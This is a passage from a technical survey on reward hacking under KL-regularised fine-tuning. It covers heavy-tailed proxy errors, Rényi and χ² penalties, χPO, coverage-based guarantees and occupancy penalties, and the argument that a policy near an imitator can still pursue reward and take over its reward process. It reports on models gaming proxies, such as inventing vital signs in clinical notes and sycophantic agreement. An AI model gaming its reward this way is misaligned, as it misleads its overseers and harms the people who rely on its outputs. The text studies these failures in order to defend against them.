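Theorem 4 gives conditions under which weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The true reward must be unbounded, both it and the error must have light tails, and the two must be independent under the base model. A short calculation explains why independence matters so much. If u and δ are independent, the tilt factorises:

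p*(u, δ) ∝ [p0(u) exp(u/β)] × [p0(δ) exp(δ/β)]

The true reward then has the same distribution as if the proxy were perfect, and lowering β moves it toward the highest values that the base model can produce. The error also rises and uses up part of the KL budget, but it does not make the outputs worse. Light tails ensure that p* exists, but they must be lighter than any exponential for it to exist at every β. For example, a reward with tail exp(−t) has a finite Z only when β is above 1.

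Independence between the error and the true reward is not enough to protect the true reward unless the error is also light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, keeping only outputs above a very high proxy score returns the average true reward to the base model's level. This happens because almost every output that passes has an extreme error and an ordinary true reward. They also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536, in most cases setting the true reward's standard deviation to twice the error's. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. In five of six cases with log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked between n = 100 and n = 1,000 and then declined.

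Light-tailed errors are not enough either if they depend on the true reward. In one counterexample, the true reward u is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when u is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased, since the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But as β falls, p* concentrates on outputs with u between −1 and 1, because only those can have large errors, and the average true reward approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit under selection by a threshold, but the calculation gives 1 there too.) With a perfect proxy, the average would be 1/β, which grows without bound as β falls.

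Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make optimising the proxy harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct errors with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but with the heaviest tails where the true reward is very low. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then drives the average true reward to minus infinity. A developer who compared the error's mean and variance on good and bad outputs would find no difference.

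A lighter tail also doesn't always mean less harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the error follows a power law and large errors tend to occur on outputs with low true reward. Selecting for proxy reward then drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the power law has a lighter tail. The harm can therefore depend as much on how bad the overrated outputs are as on how often they occur.

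### Tests on real reward models

Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

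Random samples reveal little about extreme tails, so the team also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best had a reward of only 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This particular exploit is a very inefficient use of KL divergence, because the same amount would be enough to choose only from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own outputs.

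The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out worse exploits. The team also measured the tails of the reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in u and δ would have to cancel to produce it. But it doesn't show that u and δ are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in real reward models. They suggest that this dependence explains why models trained on light-tailed rewards still suffer from overoptimisation.

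To observe the failure directly, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty during training. The model first wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual, then text made up largely of "the", with a proxy reward above a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this. The theorem's models, unlike this one, would look normal in almost every sample, so the run is better evidence that a heavy-tailed reward can be exploited than that it can be exploited at a negligible divergence.

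As a caveat to the theorem, Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They add that a bounded reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. With the error of 10,000 above, p* exists, but even at β = 500 it produces the output with that error 83% of the time if the other rewards are close to zero.

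The low-divergence models are also not the only optimum. When the proxy reward is unbounded, training might increase both it and the divergence without limit, and the true reward might rise too. Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when a developer holds the divergence to a fixed limit. Once rare, extreme errors supply most of the proxy reward, making them more extreme adds divergence, and training can offset this with the least loss of proxy reward by no longer improving ordinary answers.

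Training may also never sample such a rare error, just as it may miss the exploit in the three-output example. If it did sample one, a reward of 10,000 would stand out in the logs. The danger is greater if the model can work out which outputs the proxy overrates without first sampling them.

### Penalties that depend more on large density ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α:

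D_α(p‖p0) = [1/(α − 1)] log E_p0[(p/p0)^α]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer caps. Orders in between penalise large ratios more than KL does but less strictly than a cap. In the example with the error of 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is 11.5.

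One theorem covers rewards whose chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal tail, and a θ below 1 allows heavy tails, though not power laws. For any order α above 1, if the Rényi divergence D_α from the base model is fixed, the average reward can rise by at most a constant multiple of (D_α + constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant. The proxy reward therefore cannot grow without limit at a fixed divergence. But the constants do not vanish as the divergence goes to zero, so the theorem does not show that a small divergence means a small error. It also bounds only the proxy reward, which does not ensure that the true reward rises.

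The optimum under a Rényi budget replaces the exponential tilt with a power:

p(x) ∝ p0(x) max(r(x) − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is a threshold set by the budget. At α = 2, which corresponds to a χ² penalty, an output's density ratio grows only in proportion to its reward above the threshold. An error of 10,000 still attracts far more probability than an error of 10, but about a thousand times more when τ is near zero, instead of exp(9,990/β) times.

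Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. They remark that commonly used reward models appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. A larger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. Its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty as the model moved away from the base, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to attack a reward model's weaknesses.

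All these runs used β = 1. The Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty, which may account for part of the improvement. Comparing them with a KL penalty tuned to be equally restrictive would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the penalty's strength.

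## Guarantees that depend on what the base model's samples cover

A developer can seldom measure how heavy the tail of a proxy's errors is. It is easier to sample outputs from the base model, have experts score them for true reward, and compare those scores with the proxy's. How much the developer can learn about the fine-tuned model from this comparison depends on coverage, which is how well the base model's samples represent the outputs the fine-tuned model would produce.

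### From base-model samples to the fine-tuned model

An average over the fine-tuned model's outputs is an average over the base model's outputs weighted by the density ratio. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the size of the error δ gives

E_p[|δ|] = E_p0[(p/p0) |δ|] ≤ √C(p) × √(E_p0[δ²]), where C(p) = E_p0[(p/p0)²] = E_p[p/p0]

The first factor depends only on C(p), the average density ratio over the fine-tuned model's own outputs. The second is the root-mean-square error on base-model samples, which the check estimates. If C(p) is 100, the average error can be ten times the check's estimate.

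The χ² divergence is this average density ratio minus one:

χ²(p‖p0) = C(p) − 1 = Σₓ [p(x) − p0(x)]² / p0(x)

It is zero for identical models and grows quickly when p makes common what p0 made rare. The same argument limits how far the average error can rise above its base-model value δ̄:

E_p[δ] − δ̄ ≤ √χ²(p‖p0) × (standard deviation of δ under p0)

The two sides of the bound are equal when δ − δ̄ is proportional to p/p0 − 1, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the error. In the three-output example, where the error's standard deviation is 0.32, this bound is much closer to the true value than the KL bound is.

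| β | Gain in proxy reward | Rise in error allowed by the KL bound | Rise allowed by the χ² bound | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.21 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

At β = 5, the gain in proxy reward exceeds the largest possible rise in error, so the true reward must go up. The KL bound could not guarantee this at any β.

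A limit on χ² is stricter than a limit on KL, because KL(p‖p0) is never more than log C(p). If the average density ratio C(p) is at most 148, the KL divergence is at most 5 nats. An event with probability one in a million under the base model then has probability at most about 1.2% under p, whereas a 5-nat KL limit alone would allow 41%.

The weak point is the error estimate, which in the example would be zero if the labelled samples missed the exploit. Learning theory addresses this by assuming the true reward belongs to a known class of candidate functions. A candidate that fits n labelled samples then has a mean squared error on the base distribution of roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n. More labels reduce this error, but only if the class does contain the true reward.

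### Penalising the average density ratio

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R. Under the KL penalty, the optimum's density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, which can be nearly as large as exp(R/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a χ² term to the penalty:

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p0) − (β/2) χ²(p‖p0)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the optimum, where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

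p/p0 + log(p/p0) = (r − λ)/β

The density ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β for any output. Some output must have a ratio of at most 1, which makes the left side at most 1 for that output, and the right side can be at most R/β higher for any other output. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone.

In the three-output example at β = 0.5, the optimum under the mixed penalty gives the ordinary answer 79% of the time, the good answer 20% and the exploit 0.9%. Its true reward is 0.16, compared with −4.6 for p*. The mixed penalty is stricter at the same β because it adds a further penalty to the full KL penalty. But p* never exceeds a true reward of about 0.108 at any β, while the mixed optimum reaches 0.48 at β = 0.1. The mixed penalty still fails when β is too small. At β = 0.02, its optimum gives the exploit 20% of the time and has a true reward of −0.23.

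### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. Where DPO's loss contains the logarithm of a density ratio, χPO uses φ(z) = z + log z:

−log σ( β φ[p(x₊)/p0(x₊)] − β φ[p(x₋)/p0(x₋)] )

The method also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R. The derivation is the same as DPO's, with the mixed penalty in place of KL. The logarithm is needed because the optimum under a pure χ² penalty can give some outputs zero probability, and the model's probabilities then no longer determine the reward. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough for the guarantee.

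The change matters for outputs missing from the comparisons. In the earlier example, a model that produced the exploit 99% of the time fitted DPO's data as well as p* did. Its density ratio for the exploit is 990. Under DPO, such a model implies that the exploit's reward is about 12β higher than the ordinary answer's, which is not obviously absurd, but under χPO the implied difference is about 1,000β. The analysis of χPO assumes that implied differences in reward stay within a fixed range, which rules out such a model.

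Theorem 3.1 compares the trained model p with any other model p′. With high probability, for every p′ at once and up to constant factors,

E_p′[u] − E_p[u] ≲ ε √C(p′) + β C(p′) + ε²/β

where ε² is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by the number of comparisons, n. The first term is the error in judging p′, and the second is the cost of penalising it. The last term limits exploitation. The reward model's overestimate of the trained model is at most about ε√C(p), which could be very large, but the objective subtracts (β/2)C(p). The difference between the two is never more than ε²/(2β), however far the model has moved. A KL penalty cannot cancel the overestimate in this way, because C(p) can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

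With the best β for a given p′, the shortfall is about ε√C(p′). The trained model is therefore nearly as good as any model whose outputs the base model covers well, and never much worse than the base model, for which C = 1. Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only the model being matched. Ordinary DPO has a guarantee only under all-policy coverage, where the data must cover every model that training could produce. That condition is unlikely to hold for language models, because training could produce models that write many kinds of strange text.

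The theorem has practical limitations. The number of comparisons it requires includes a factor of e^(4R), about 500 million for R = 5. Huang's team attributes this factor to the assumed model of human preference. When two outputs differ greatly in reward, people almost always choose the same one, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The theorem also requires preferences to come from a single reward function. The team proves that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage if people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

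### An example where DPO fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible outputs. A safe answer has base probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare outputs have probability 1/(2n) each, and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. The remaining output is common and worthless. With n comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare output appears in the data. The learner then can't reliably pick the better rare output, but it could still give the safe answer.

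When n = 10,000 and β = 0.054, DPO's optimum produces the worthless rare output as often as the safe answer, so it loses half of the safe answer's reward. The optimum under the mixed penalty loses about 0.1% of that reward at the same n and β. With any smaller β, DPO's optimum loses even more.

In this four-output version, DPO with β = 0.11 stays close enough to the base model to avoid the rare output and still moves most of the probability to the safe answer, losing only about 2%. The paper argues that no setting works because a larger β makes DPO too conservative, which is too strong a claim for this example. A more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix extends the failure to every β. The simple example shows that the range of safe settings is narrower for DPO.

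The experiments on real text support the same conclusion. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
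| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's usual setting, β = 0.05 and a single pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training, although it also got worse with long training at β = 0.05. This lower sensitivity helps a developer who cannot tune against the true reward. But χPO also kept the model closer to the base in KL divergence at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall.

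### Fast learning under the KL penalty

Another line of theory is more favourable to KL. It measures success by the penalised objective J itself, calculated with the true reward. Let p*_u be the tilted distribution for u. By the identity from the beginning, a model p falls short of the best J by β KL(p‖p*_u). If p is instead the tilt for r = u + δ, and the error is small compared with β, then

shortfall in J ≈ Var(δ) / (2β)

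where the variance is over outputs from p*_u. The shortfall depends on the square of the error, because J is curved around its maximum. Squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, so reducing the shortfall tenfold takes ten times as many labels. Without a penalty, it generally takes a hundred times as many.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) was the first paper to prove such a rate for this problem. For a shortfall of τ, its method needs a number of labels proportional to the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βτ). D² measures how much two candidate rewards can differ on a single output when they agree on average over base-model samples. The method collects labels in two stages, the second using outputs of a partly trained model, which is why poor coverage adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it.

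Many developers have only a fixed dataset. For that case, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same dependence on τ under single-policy coverage. Its pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin from each estimated reward based on the estimate's uncertainty, then tilts the base model by the result. With high probability, the reduced estimates may underrate outputs but do not overrate them, so errors matter only on outputs that the ideal model would produce. The paper also proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under KL, but that it disappears with a χ² penalty because the penalty keeps both the ideal model and the learned one close to the base. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves similar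 rates for the opposite divergence, KL(p0‖p). *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) surveys extensions to games and multi-step tasks.

The fast rate requires a strong enough penalty. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give nearly exact rates for S prompts with A possible outputs each, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no density ratio p*_u/p0 exceeds M. Ignoring logarithms, the shortfall is

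SAM/(βn) if β is at least √(SAM/n), and √(SAM/n) otherwise

If SAM is 10,000 and there are a million labels, the fast rate requires β above about 0.1. M can be as large as e^(1/β), which is 22,000 at β = 0.1. For whole texts, A is enormous, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

These theorems do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who measure plain true reward. J counts divergence from the base model as a cost, so a model can be nearly optimal for J and still earn little more true reward than the base model. For any model p′, the optimality of p*_u implies

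E_p′[u] − E_{p*_u}[u] ≤ β KL(p′‖p0)

For this bound to ensure that p*_u comes within τ of p′ in plain reward, β must be about τ/KL(p′‖p0). Substituting that into 1/(βτ) gives KL(p′‖p0)/τ² labels, so the number of labels grows as 1/τ² instead of at the fast rate of 1/τ. Lowering β also raises the limit on M exponentially.

The learning results for KL and χPO both assume that labels are noisy but correct on average, so the proxy's error vanishes as data accumulate. This assumption matters more for reward exploitation, because if labellers consistently prefer confident wrong answers, more of their labels will not correct the proxy.

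### Proxies that stay wrong

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the proxy to be permanently wrong. They require only that it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the situations the base model encounters and the actions it takes in them. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as occurring when a model optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base model.

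People usually design proxies to track the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. A system trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

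Let Δr and Δu be the changes in average proxy and true reward from the base model, and let s_r and s_u be the two rewards' standard deviations under the base model. Theorem 5.1 states that

Δu/s_u ≥ (1/ρ) [ Δr/s_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(p‖p0)) ]

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model and subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy, the remainder has variance 1 − ρ², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any rise in the proxy's average beyond that bound must come from the true reward.

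In the three-output example, ρ is about 0.57. At β = 3, the theorem guarantees that p* improves the true reward by at least 0.011, and the actual improvement is 0.013. At β = 1, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.58, and the actual loss is 0.45. So p* can be provably safe when the KL penalty is strong enough, although the guarantee comes from the χ² divergence of p*.

Up to constants, the right side of the theorem's bound is E_p[r] − λ√χ²(p‖p0) with λ = s_r √(1 − ρ²), which suggests maximising this quantity. The right side is zero for the base model, so it is at least zero for the maximiser, whose true reward therefore cannot be lower than the base model's. This prevents reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The maximiser may be the base model itself, so a gain is not guaranteed. For every ρ below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both rewards,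 yet the bound is never positive. In these tasks, much of the variation in reward comes from the starting situation, which the policy cannot choose. With a single prompt, a small enough shift toward high proxy reward always makes the bound positive.

The developer still has to know ρ. If the exploit is missing from the labelled samples in the three-output example, the two rewards agree on every sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

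### Tasks with many steps

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, p is a distribution over responses. An agent instead acts repeatedly, and its actions change the situations it meets later. Its occupancy measure is the long-run distribution of situations and actions that it visits, with later steps discounted:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(situation s and action a at step t)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The agent's total reward, suitably scaled, is the average reward under μ. Theorem 5.1 therefore holds for agents when the χ² divergence is between occupancy measures.

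The usual penalty instead compares the two models' choices of action in each situation and averages the divergence over time. Small differences can accumulate, so an average of 0.01 nats per step becomes 10 nats between whole histories after 1,000 steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw's team found a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy in each situation, because the proxy penalised insulin use, but the patient's glucose still drifted far outside the healthy range.

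They prove that this weakness is general. For any penalty built from a standard family of divergences between action distributions, however the developer scales it, there is a task where some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised objective but worse on true reward.

Computing an occupancy measure exactly is impractical, so the team trained a second network to tell the agent's visited situations and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the log of the density ratio. They tested the method in the traffic and diabetes simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored the political damage from lockdowns, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered. They also fine-tuned a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and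 a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Per-action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
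| Per-action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as per-action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as per-action | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. Per-action penalties prevented this, but did not clearly improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Occupancy penalties improved on the base policy in all four multi-step tasks, and in the glucose task they recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward.

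The case for χ² over KL is weaker. In the language-model task, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations but not actions. However, χ² worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. This matters because the table shows each method at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer would not have the true reward to choose that strength.

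### Labelling what the base model rarely produces

A developer can also improve coverage by changing which outputs the experts label. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure in which experts label n outputs, the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, and training then starts from the base model with the corrected judge r. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution ν, and training reaches the tilted distribution, then

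J_u(p*_u) − J_u(p*_r) ≤ (1/(2β)) × K(ν) × Var_ν(u − r)

where J_u is the penalised objective with the true reward. The variance is the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that the experts labelled. K(ν) is the largest density ratio, relative to ν, of any tilted distribution on the path between p*_r and p*_u. If ν is the base model, K can be enormous, for the same reason that the density ratio of p* can be.

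The developer doesn't know u, so K must be small for every true reward reasonably close to the current judge, where "close" means that the difference has limited variance and range. The best ν, which the team calls the envelope, gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilted distributions gives it. To sample from the envelope, the team first optimises a model against the uncorrected judge, then draws outputs from this model and keeps rarer ones with higher probability. In effect, the developer lets a preliminary model exploit the judge and has experts label what it produces.

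In the three-output example at β = 0.5, the preliminary model produces the exploit 93% of the time, so the first few outputs labelled would almost certainly include it. Favouring rare outputs matters when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts, because the most overrated kind would otherwise dominate the sample.

The team analyses a simplified problem in which N equally bad outputs share a total base probability of q, the judge overrates all of them, and a label corrects the judge only on the output that received it. Finding them all takes about (N/q) log N labels on base-model samples but only about N log N on envelope samples, and no other distribution needs substantially fewer labels than the envelope. If one in a thousand base-model samples is bad, the envelope needs about a thousandth as many labels as the base model.

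A test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, matches this calculation. The base model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The test allowed only the correct answer and the user's, so the tilted distribution could be computed exactly. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting toward the judge at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on samples from the base model, but the same number of labels on samples from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

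The other experiment was more realistic. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs, so training on its scores rewarded the model for inventing them. Another language model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the team then trained the note-writing model with DPO. GPT-5.6 Terra assessed the results in place of physicians.

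| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base-model samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels were enough to prevent the harm, but quality barely rose above the base model's, so in this experiment the method mainly avoided a loss. The theory also requires the true reward to lie within a chosen distance of the judge, which the team says developers typically cannot verify. Experts can label only what the preliminary model produces. If an exploit does not appear during that model's training, it stays in the judge, and the final model may still learn to use it.

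## When the base model is itself the weak point

The KL penalty depends on how probable an output is under the base model, not on whether the output is good. It therefore discourages an exploit only if the base model rarely produces it, and the defence can fail if the base model makes bad behaviour too likely. Learning can also fail if the base model is overconfident in situations its training data barely covers.

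### Exploits the base model already tries

Suppose the base model shows some behaviour with probability q. A fine-tuned model that always shows it, and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the outputs that do, has a KL divergence from the base model of log(1/q) nats. This divergence is 13.8 nats for an exploit that the base model tries once in a million attempts, but 4.6 for one that it tries once in a hundred, which is less than either of the budgets Ziegler's team used. If the fine-tuned model produces the more common exploit half the time, the divergence can be as low as 1.6 nats.

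The model incurs this penalty once per output, regardless of length. If a text begins with a decision to cheat and continues as the base model would after such a beginning, the continuation adds nothing to the divergence. A commenter on the forum post *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* similarly argues that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still reason its way to reward hacking in fluent paragraphs. The penalty does apply to plans, but its size depends on how rare a plan is in the base model, not on the plan's consequences.

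Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers before they use rewards, so p0 can inherit any cheating in those examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) varied the share of reward-hacking examples in such data while keeping the amount of data fixed. Higher shares made small models start hacking earlier in the reinforcement learning that followed, and 5% was enough to trigger hacking in most of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding that about 1% is enough. If a base model hacked at these rates, making the hack certain would require a KL divergence of 3.0 nats at 5% and 4.6 nats at 1%.

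*Wrong the Same Way* also uses the tilted distribution p* as a null model for hacking. If an automatic checker gives correct answers and exploits the same reward, p* keeps the base model's ratio of exploits to correct answers at any β. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time and cheats 1% of the time. Exploits are then about 5% of the accepted answers, and their share of all answers under p* never exceeds that. If the base model solves a harder problem only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 1% of the time, the share of exploits under p* approaches 91% as β falls. Real training can depart from these figures in either direction, because what the model learns on one prompt affects its behaviour on others.

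### Close to an imitator, far from the people

A base model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training data. Designers may trust those people never to do certain things, but the KL penalty measures how far the trained policy is from the base model, which imitates them imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference between the people and the model can remove most of the penalty's protection.

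Let h be the distribution of the trusted people's behaviour. Training the imitator p0 makes KL(h‖p0) small, and the penalty makes KL(p‖p0) small for the policy p. The designers want KL(p‖h) to be small too, but KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(p‖h) can be large even when the other two are small.

Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that a fine-tuned model can have zero KL divergence from its base model and infinite KL divergence from the trusted people the base model imitates. Suppose the people's coin (h) never lands heads, but the base model (p0) gives heads a probability of 1% because it has seen only finitely many tosses. Then KL(h‖p0) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the fine-tuned model (p) is identical to the base model, KL(p‖p0) is 0, but KL(p‖h) is infinite because p sometimes produces heads and h never does. If heads stands for a disastrous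 action with a high proxy reward, an optimiser can make that action certain with a KL(p‖p0) of about 4.6 nats.

### Why more data may not help

In the coin example, a better imitator would give heads a lower probability. But in new situations, which Theorem 1 of the paper addresses, even an ideal imitator can't rule out such behaviour, however much data it has.

The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It gives every computer program that could have generated the data a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The proof has four steps.

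1. Take any program that has predicted the trusted people's actions so far, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until the event happens and then pursues high reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits this takes. They describe the reward function, the event, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a search procedure.
3. The second program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Both have made identical predictions, since the event has never happened, so the data cannot have changed this ratio.
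4. When the event happens, programs that switch to pursuing reward hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's belief. The density ratio between the reward-seeking policy and the imitator is therefore at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.)

The required KL divergence does not depend on how well the trusted people behave or on how long the policy then runs. More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching step T counts as an event, and some enormous values of T, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, have very short descriptions.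 A policy can imitate the base model with zero KL divergence until such an event occurs, then use all the divergence it is allowed.

The argument also applies to a penalty with a fixed β. If a policy achieves reward v with a KL divergence of 0.69Δ nats from the base model, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an expected reward of at least v − 0.69βΔ. At β = 0.001 and Δ = 100 bits, this bound is within 0.07 of v, when the maximum reward is 1.

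### How far real models meet the assumptions

The conclusion implies danger only if achieving near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that assigns it. The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists, so training would still have to find it.

The size of Δ matters too. A lifetime budget of 10 nats covers about 14 bits and one of 20 nats about 29, which is very little code in an ordinary programming language. A tight enough budget could therefore still exclude the dangerous policy. One term in Δ is also hard to estimate, because the target number includes the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues note that whoever constructs the argument can choose v to make this number simple, perhaps with some loss of reward.

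A language model minimises the same prediction error as Solomonoff induction, and several researchers argue that neural networks generalise well because they similarly favour simple explanations. This makes the theorem relevant to real models. But Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and a language model does not explicitly perform Bayesian inference, so the theorem does not establish that a particular network gives any particular simple behaviour a probability of 2^(−Δ).

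Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which caps how much probability can move, fails even if the base model perfectly copies the trusted people. An optimiser under this limit increases the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward. In the three-output example, a limit of 0.1 would raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 10.1% and reduce the true reward to about −0.4. Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL is the wrong divergence. A KL limit at least ensures that what is impossible under the base model stays impossible.

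### The silent teacher

To test the argument, the team fine-tuned an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

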